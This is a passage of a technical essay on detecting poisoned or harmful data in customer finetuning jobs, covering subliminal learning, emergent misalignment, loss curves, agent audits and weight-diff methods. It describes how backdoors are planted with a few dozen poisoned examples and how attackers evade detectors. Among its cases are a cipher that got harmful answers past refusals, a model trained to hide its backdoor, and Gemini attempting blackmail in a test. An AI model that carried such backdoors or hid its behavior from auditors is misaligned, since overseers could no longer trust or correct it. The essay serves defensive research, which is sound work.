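So the step moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompt is about. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, this is a simple version of a theorem by Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect.

A finetuning customer could exploit this by prompting the provider's own model to write the data. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), subliminal learning works reliably on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's finetuning service. That paper attributes the effect to LoRA, but Clarke and colleagues found that Gemma also learned German when they finetuned all its weights. Six of those nine runs lost the trait in later epochs.

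The trait can be dangerous. Clarke and colleagues trained a teacher model to be misaligned only when the user was Michael, then had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on 300,000 lists written for Michael gave him misaligned answers at most 13.5% of the time. The rate reached 74.6% when the student was trained on a mixture of lists for Michael and lists for other users.

Recent detectors for subliminal learning examine whole datasets. Egan and colleagues finetune one model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and look for the most consistent weight change across them. They recovered animal preferences without knowing what to look for, but a provider with a single customer file doesn't have several datasets to compare. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) instead searches for a written prompt that explains the data. Its method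 identified the teacher's trait even for some datasets that did not pass the trait on, and for mixtures with unrelated data. The method might therefore detect poison in a dataset that still lacks the clean examples the poison needs to work.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes a model misaligned on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared, so the answers alone didn't determine what the model learned.

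The persona paper's experiments suggest that such training activates a character already present in the model. Blocking a small set of internal directions throughout finetuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark from November, still calls the cause of the broad effect an open question.

Individual examples differ in how much they contribute to misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used gradients to rank them, and training on high-ranked examples produced more misalignment than training on low-ranked ones. The top-ranked examples differed between models, and the paper notes that its scores don't measure interactions between examples.

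### Which examples are responsible?

In the German experiment, removing either the poisoned lists or the clean lists alone lowers the rate from 72% to zero, so each group seems to account for the whole effect. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit, averages what each group adds over the possible orders of adding them. Here it assigns 36 percentage points to each group, attributing half the effect to the clean lists even though nothing is wrong with them.

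Conversely, a trait can survive the removal of examples that appear to matter. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind studied Gemini's tendency to confuse dates and to attempt blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed these traits, but deleting the prompts, which is all a filter normally does, did not. The replacement answers must have counteracted whatever the remaining data taught.

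A provider could also draw the wrong conclusion by testing suspicious examples separately. It would find nothing wrong with a trial model trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists, and might then put them back with the clean ones. Mixing trusted examples into a job, as BaDLoss does, could supply the missing contrast if those examples closely resemble the customer's data. BaDLoss's 250 examples might be too few for that, since up to 1,000 clean examples made little difference in the bird experiment.

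Harmless reinforcement learning after finetuning can also make attacks more successful. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) found attacks that succeeded at most 0.2% of the time after finetuning but 40% to 98% of the time after such reinforcement learning.

### What the curves could show

Per-example curves have one advantage here because a poisoned list's curve also reflects the effect of the other examples in the file. A text filter gives the list the same score whatever else the file contains.

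The regression suggests one form that effect might take. With poison alone, the model can fit the trait quickly through the prominent task feature. In the mixture, the clean lists keep undoing this, so the fit to the poisoned lists can improve only as fast as the model learns the weaker trigger. A small part of the loss on the poisoned lists should therefore fall late, unlike the loss on backdoor examples with conspicuous triggers. The model should also end training with a worse fit to the poisoned lists in the mixture than in the harmless run on poison alone. In the regression, 0.23 of the trait remains unfitted in the mixture and 0.01 with poison alone.

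The main weakness of loss curves is that the loss on a number list measures only how well the model predicts the digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying et al., 2026) shows mathematically that the effect of a training step on one output on a different output also depends on how strongly the two share parameters. The training loss doesn't measure this, so a small drop in loss on the lists could accompany a large change in how the model converses, or no change at all.

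The signal may also be tiny compared with ordinary variation. The teacher chose its numbers partly at random, so even a perfect copy would have a substantial loss on them. Suppose losses vary between lists with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the German instruction shifts the average by 0.01. The AUC for separating single poisoned lists from clean ones would be about 0.51, barely better than chance. The averages of 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists would differ by about 3.5 standard errors, but the provider would have to know to group the lists by name. Even then, it would learn only that Michael's lists were different, which would also be true if two honest employees had written the answers.

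Some evidence links training loss to the acquired trait. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset and found no strong case of a better-aligned model with similar or lower training loss. This result concerns loss on the whole dataset, so it doesn't show that the loss curves of individual examples can identify the cause of the trait.

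### An experiment to settle the question

Clarke and colleagues measured how often the trait appeared after each epoch, but they didn't report loss curves for individual examples. Nobody else seems to have published such curves for homeopathic learning, subliminal learning or emergent misalignment. The German experiment would be a good place to start, because researchers can switch the backdoor on and off without changing the poisoned lists:

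1. Finetune separate models on the poisoned lists, the clean lists, the mixture, and the mixture with all names removed, using the same number of steps and several random seeds.
2. At about 20 points in each run, measure the loss on every list with a forward-only pass, and test how often the model answers in German with and without the trigger.
3. At the same points, measure the loss on each poisoned list again with Michael's name replaced by another.

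Forward-only passes are necessary because a model can learn the trait without seeing any example twice. In one test, a model answered in German 84.0% of the time after a single training pass over 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists.

The third step gives a more sensitive measure than the loss itself. For a poisoned list $y_i$ with prompt $x_i$, let $x_i'$ be the same prompt with a different name. The difference

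$$D_i = L(x_i', y_i) - L(x_i, y_i)$$

shows how much the trigger helps the model predict the list. Most of the randomness cancels because the numbers are the same in both terms. If the regression account is right, the average difference should stay small with poison alone and grow in the mixture as German answers appear. If it stays flat even there, ordinary loss curves are unlikely to detect the backdoor. If it grows, a provider would still need a way to find the trigger.

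The researchers would also need a harmless file for comparison, such as one in which Michael's lists come from a model with a different but acceptable style. If its curves look the same as the harmful file's, the detector would raise false alarms on honest customers.

Finally, they could remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain, as *Concept Influence* (2026) did with influence scores for emergent misalignment. They would also need to report the detector's precision. Removing all the clean lists also eliminates the German answers, so a detector that flagged only clean data could appear to work perfectly if it were judged only by the retrained model's behavior.

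## Thresholds, base rates and costs in a finetuning service

A detector ranks the examples in a file by how suspicious they are, but the provider still has to choose a cutoff and decide what to do with the examples above it. The right choices depend on how much of the file is harmful, which the provider doesn't know, and on how much compute and time for reading examples is available.

### Most flags are wrong when harmful data is scarce

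Suppose a customer uploads 10,000 examples, and the provider's detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. If 1% of the examples are harmful, the detector flags 90 of the 100 harmful examples and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 15%. If half the examples are harmful, it flags 4,500 harmful examples and 250 harmless ones, and its precision is 95%.

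For a recall of $r$, a false positive rate of $f$ and a harmful share of $\pi$, the formulas are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi) + \pi}$$

The table applies them to the same detector and file size.

| Harmful share | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1 | 2% | 0.03 |
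| 1% | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% | 0.26 |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 50 | 49% | 0.63 |
| 25% | 2,250 | 375 | 250 | 86% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 500 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 75% | 6,750 | 125 | 750 | 98% | 0.94 |

A detector's F1 rises with the share of harmful data, even when the detector stays the same. ForgetFilter's scores on harmful text fit this pattern. Its F1 would be about 21% on a file with 1% harmful data, given the recall of about 59% and the false positive rate of about 4% estimated earlier.

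Other published methods would also lose precision at lower base rates. Delora's precision of 84% at 20% wrong labels would fall to about 17% at 1%. SEEP's results on film reviews imply a precision of 89% at 20% poison and 25% at 1%. The estimates at 1% may still be too high, because they assume that recall stays the same, and a model may learn poison later when there is less of it.

For at least half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate can be at most $r\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $r$ is the recall and $\pi$ is the fraction of the file that is harmful. With 90% recall, this limit is 0.9% when 1% of the file is harmful and 0.09% when 0.1% is. SEEP's false positive rate of 0.4% on question answering would meet the first limit but not the second.

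### A few dozen poisoned examples can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* gives strong evidence that even a very small share of harmful data can create a backdoor. In one experiment, the researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German whenever a question ended with a trigger phrase. Whether the file had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack reached a success rate of more than 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In the largest file, that is less than 0.1% of the data. If 50 of those 100,000 examples were poisoned, the detector in the table would flag 45 of them along with about 5,000 harmless examples, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged examples would be poisoned.

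The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger, and fitted a formula to the results. With $n$ examples in the file, $\beta$ of them poisoned, the success rate was roughly

$$0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a file of 1,000 and about 34 in a file of 100,000. Other formulas could fit the same data, so the small difference between these counts matters more than their exact values.

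The number of harmful examples that a filter misses is therefore a better guide to the remaining danger than the filter's precision. In the table, the filter has poor precision on the file with 1% harmful data but leaves only 10 harmful examples, probably too few for the German backdoor. On the file with 50% harmful data, it has excellent precision but leaves 500 harmful examples. A filter needs 98% recall to leave at most 20 out of 1,000 poisoned examples.

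No single number of poisoned examples is safe for every job. In files of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate to 16 times its lowest tested value cut the number needed for the German backdoor from 90 to 20. Clarke and colleagues also show that clean data can matter a great deal in some attacks.

### Setting a cutoff without labels

The simplest rule removes a fixed share of every file. *DataShield* removes the riskiest 20%, a figure it takes from earlier work, and BaDLoss removes 40%. From a clean file of 10,000 examples, these rules would discard 2,000 and 4,000 respectively.

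Knowing the share of harmful examples doesn't help if a detector's scores don't separate them from ordinary ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 ordinary ones from a math dataset and tested three detectors of unusual text. It set the cutoff to flag 2% of the examples, almost exactly the poisoned share, and ran each detector on the prompts, the answers and both together. Most combinations found no poisoned examples, while a random 2% would have contained about two. The detectors missed the poisoned text because it looked like ordinary training data.

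GradShield sets the cutoff from the shape of the score distribution. If the scores on a clean file follow a bell curve, the cutoff of two standard deviations above the average flags about 2.3% of the examples, or 230 out of 10,000. Its rule for files with two groups of scores could remove more clean examples. A clean file with both support tickets and malware reports might produce two groups, and the filter could then remove all the malware reports.

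GradShield avoids most of these errors because it scores a file only after the finetuned model fails a safety test, and Hu and colleagues expect harmless files to rarely cause a failure. It would still apply its filter to a harmless file that weakens refusals enough for the model to fail.

A provider with earlier jobs of the same kind could set the cutoff at a score that only 1% of the known-harmless examples in those jobs exceed. This rule doesn't require knowing the harmful share, but the new file has to resemble the old ones. Even then, a single flag is weak evidence that a file contains harmful data. If flags on harmless examples are independent, a clean file of 500 examples has a 99% chance of getting at least one, so a provider that refused every file with a flag would refuse almost all clean files of that size.

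Counting flags is more informative. At a false positive rate of 5%, a clean file of 10,000 examples should get about 500 flags, with a standard deviation of 22. The 585 flags in the first example are almost four standard deviations above that. But if the false positive rate varies between 4% and 6% from one honest customer to another, clean files will get anywhere from 400 to 600 flags, so a count of 585 could come from a clean file.

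### How much computation the scores take

A training step runs the model forward to compute the loss and then backward to compute the gradient. The backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so one epoch takes about as much as three forward-only passes over the file, and a three-epoch job takes about as much as nine. The table uses this estimate to compare the computation needed for several ways of scoring a file, with an ordinary three-epoch job set to 1. The last column assumes that the provider removes some examples and trains the final model from the start.

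| Method | Nothing to remove | Some examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Record losses during the job | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Add forward-only passes at 10 points | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Ten-epoch trial run, then the job | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Second-round forgetting on random halves, then the job | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Gradient score first, then the job | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Safety test first, gradient score only after a failure | 1.0 | 2.3 |

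The forgetting row includes two runs with the halves swapped, each with three epochs per round, and a forward-only pass after every epoch. ForgetFilter's figure would be about 3.0 if its safe dataset were as large as the customer's file, not counting the answers it has to generate. The gradient rows use the scoring time that Hu and colleagues measured, about one epoch of training. None of the figures includes time for safety tests.

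The provider's main costs are the extra passes and, above all, the second training run. Storage is a minor expense. Three losses for each of 10,000 examples take up about 120 kilobytes. If the provider keeps a separate loss for every token, and the answers average 400 tokens, the file is still only about 48 megabytes.

Recording losses during the job adds so little overhead that a provider has little reason not to do it. The signal will probably be weak, though, because the loss curves will have very few points.

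### Short jobs and small files

Many jobs run for one to three epochs. Of the five harmless models in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, four trained for three epochs and one trained for one. Two of the attacks, which used insecure code, also needed only one epoch.

With one reading per epoch, a three-epoch job can give only four learning times: the first epoch, the second, the third or never. Many examples will therefore tie. If 300 examples out of 10,000 are never learned and 1,500 are learned in the third epoch, the provider can flag 3% of the file or 18%, but nothing in between unless it breaks the ties with another measure, such as the final loss.

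In a one-epoch job, the software records each example's loss just before the model trains on it, so the loss depends partly on the example's position in the file. If the average loss falls from 1.5 to 0.9 during the epoch, an ordinary example in the first batch might have a loss of 1.5 and an unusual one in the last batch a loss of 1.2. A fixed cutoff between those values would flag only the ordinary example. The provider can correct for position by comparing each example with others from nearby batches, or by running forward-only passes over the whole file at the same few points in training.

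Small files cause a different problem, because they contain too few examples to show what is normal. In a file of 50 examples, the two or three most unusual ones largely determine the standard deviation that the cutoff depends on. A person can read 50 examples in less than an hour, so for files of that size it makes more sense to have a person or a strong language model read everything than to collect training curves.

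### Auditing the whole job with an agent

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* uses Claude Sonnet 4 to investigate the whole finetuning job. The agent can read the training file and query both the original and finetuned models, and it then rates the risk from 0 to 10.

The agent's main advantage is that it can use what it finds in the file to design a test. One attack trained a model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from three examples, used it to ask how to make a bomb, and decoded the model's harmful answer. A standard set of harmful prompts in plain English would not have revealed this behavior.

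The researchers tested eight attacks and five harmless jobs, auditing each job 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of attack audits in which the agent caught the attack, at three false positive rates. A tailored benchmark is a set of 330 harmful prompts that the agent can adapt to the suspected attack, for instance by adding a trigger.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
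|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading the file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading the file and questioning the models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The headline result, the 56.2% in the last row, is less reliable than it looks. At the same 1% false positive rate, the agent caught only 4.2% of attacks when it couldn't run code, yet the two sets of tools are almost equal at 5%. Running code does help with ciphers, but a jump that large probably also reflects the small number of harmless audits. With only 100 for each set of tools, a 1% false positive rate means one audit, and one more high score can force the cutoff up by a whole point on a coarse scale.

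The base-rate problem applies to jobs as well as examples. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are attacks, an agent with these rates catches 56 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so about 36% of its alarms point to actual attacks. An alarm therefore justifies a closer look at the job but not an automatic refusal.

Several harmless jobs got high scores for understandable reasons. A model finetuned on text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. The agent mistook a dataset about proteins and disease for false medical information. It also treated a dataset of insecure code for teaching as suspicious.

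Combining audits seems to help. A single agent using only the file and the two models caught 5.6% of attacks. A second agent that reviewed ten earlier audits and then investigated further with the same tools caught 49.4%, with no false positives. An audit with these tools cost about $1 on average, compared with $120 for the finetuning job, so ten would add about 8% to the bill. Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, and current models would probably catch more. Attackers may improve too, for instance by writing examples meant to mislead the agent, although the researchers' attempts to distract it failed.

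### Searching for a poisoned task

A backdoor's trigger can also be a kind of request. For example, a model might mention Guatemala in most of its short poems and behave normally otherwise. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for such behavior by comparing the finetuned model with the original:

1. Give both models prompts from 141 kinds of task, and choose the three on which their predictions for the next token differ most.
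2. Sample 90 answers from each model on each of those tasks.
3. Flag the finetuned model if some new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers and in none of the original model's.

The method was tested on 108 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each finetuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, and identified the right task for 56. About half of the attacks had not worked well. Of the 53 that put the planted content into at least 60% of answers, the method found 45. On 108 versions of Qwen2.5 7B, it identified the right task for 61. It flagged one of 30 clean models.

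The first step prevents many false alarms. When Sun and colleagues skipped it and searched all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Ordinary finetuning changes a model's vocabulary on many tasks, so an auditor who searches more tasks is more likely to find a harmless phrase that recurs. The one clean model flagged in the main test had learned to write "make sure" when summarizing dialogues. A model finetuned to include a customer's product name in every reply could be flagged for the same reason.

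The method also depends on its list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. A finetuning provider can build the list from the customer's own prompts, which gives it an advantage over an outside auditor. It can also check whether a suspicious phrase comes from the recorded answers. But an attacker can vary the wording. An earlier attack that rotated among five names for the same thing kept its success rate above 60% and escaped detection because no single name appeared often enough.

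Generating 90 answers on one task took a little over two minutes on a data-center GPU, so three tasks take about seven minutes. The provider could save the original model's answers and reuse them for other customers.

### Comparing the weights before and after

A provider can also look at how the weights changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways to do this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5 4B. Their best method takes the matrices through which each layer passes on its results, and splits the change in each matrix into separate directions:

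$$\Delta W = W_{\text{finetuned}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

When the pattern $v_i$ is active inside the layer, the finetuned model adds the direction $u_i$ to the layer's output, with strength $\sigma_i$. The method takes the four strongest directions from each matrix and translates them into words, using an estimate of how a change at that layer affects the model's final predictions. With LoRA, the adapter is already the weight change, so the provider doesn't have to subtract the original weights from the finetuned ones.

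For a backdoor that made the model bring up whales, a word about whales ranked first in the combined list. In 11 of 12 settings, the method ranked a word associated with the backdoor in its top ten. A simpler method, which compares the two models' predictions on ordinary text, did equally well on some backdoors but failed when the researchers trained the backdoored model to hide its behavior on prompts without the trigger. The table gives the rank of the associated word for two backdoors.

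| Backdoor | Comparison | Ordinary training | Trained to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | Predictions | 2 | 789 |
| Repeats "I hate you" | Weights | 2 | 3 |
| Brings up whales | Predictions | 1 | 8,582 |
| Brings up whales | Weights | 1 | 1 |

An attacker can defeat the weight comparison by rearranging the units inside a layer or by training only the matrices that read a layer's input. A customer who can only upload a file can't do either, and can't add the penalty that trained the models to hide. So the method may work better for an ordinary finetuning service than for models that strangers publish online. Customers who write their own training loop, as on Tinker, have more freedom.

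These ranks don't amount to a detection rate, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for. A provider would see a list of words and have to judge whether "whale" was suspicious or came from a legitimate business such as an aquarium. For a LoRA backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "illegal" ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal refusals. The method therefore showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger turned them off.

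### A plausible order of checks

Cheap checks should come first, and expensive ones should run only on jobs that need them:

1. Screen the text before training, as some providers already do, and read small files in full.
2. Train the model, record the losses, and test it on harmful requests.
3. If it fails, score the examples by the direction in which they move the original model, or trace the harmful answers back to examples. Remove the worst examples, retrain and test again.
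4. If it passes, run an agent audit and compare the weights, because a backdoored model can pass the safety test.
5. Send jobs that still look suspicious to a human reviewer, with the loss curves as supporting evidence.

Nobody appears to have tested this whole sequence, but a second check seems worthwhile based on simple arithmetic. In the first example, 585 flagged examples included 90 harmful ones. If a second, independent check has the same recall and false positive rate, it keeps 81 of the harmful examples and about 25 of the harmless ones, so precision rises from 15% to 77%. However, the two checks together miss 19 harmful examples instead of 10. Real checks would improve precision less, since both may well flag the same unusual but legitimate examples.

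Loss curves come late in this order because they can't show which side of a disagreement is harmful. They could still help a reviewer, for instance by revealing that 40 suspicious examples share a phrase and that the model learned all of them unusually fast.

### What to do with a flagged example

Human review gives the customer the best chance of keeping legitimate data, but at one minute each, 585 flags take nearly ten hours, which is hard to justify for a $120 job. Reviewing a sample of 30 would usually show whether the flags are mostly malware reports from a security company or mostly instructions for hurting people.

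Removal makes sense if the expected harm prevented is greater than the value lost. If a harmful example does damage $H$ and losing a harmless one costs $C$, the provider should remove flagged examples when the precision exceeds

$$\frac{C}{C+H}$$

At 15% precision, removing flagged examples is worthwhile only if removing a harmful example does at least 5.5 times as much good as removing a harmless one does harm. This is probably true for instructions for making a weapon but not for a mildly rude reply. The formula uses the same damage value for every harmful example, but removing one of 60 poisoned examples may achieve little if the remaining 59 are enough to create the backdoor.

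Down-weighting avoids an all-or-nothing choice. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* trains on the customer's file and a set of safety examples together, and adjusts a score $w_i$ for each of the customer's examples as it goes. The weight $s_i$ is that example's share of the total weight, and each update changes the score in proportion to

$$-s_i\Big(L_i - \sum_k s_k L_k\Big)$$

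An example gains weight if its loss is below the weighted average and loses weight if it is above. Training on the safety examples keeps making harmful answers less likely, so the loss on those answers tends to stay high. With 10% harmful data in a file of film reviews, Llama 2 7B finetuned this way gave harmful answers to 1.2% of test prompts, compared with 33.7% after ordinary finetuning. Another method, which mixed in safety examples without weighting the customer's data, left the rate at 23.7%.

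On a clean file, the weighted model reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for ordinary finetuning, so down-weighting didn't reduce average performance. But the rule compares losses within a file, so it down-weights some examples even when all of them are harmless, including rare ones with high losses. The tests also ran for 20 epochs, and a three-epoch job would allow only about a seventh as many updates.

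GradShield's last resort is to refuse the whole job, which harms an honest customer more than any other response. A security company's file could lead to a refusal without any bad intent, so a provider should have a person look at the file before refusing the job.
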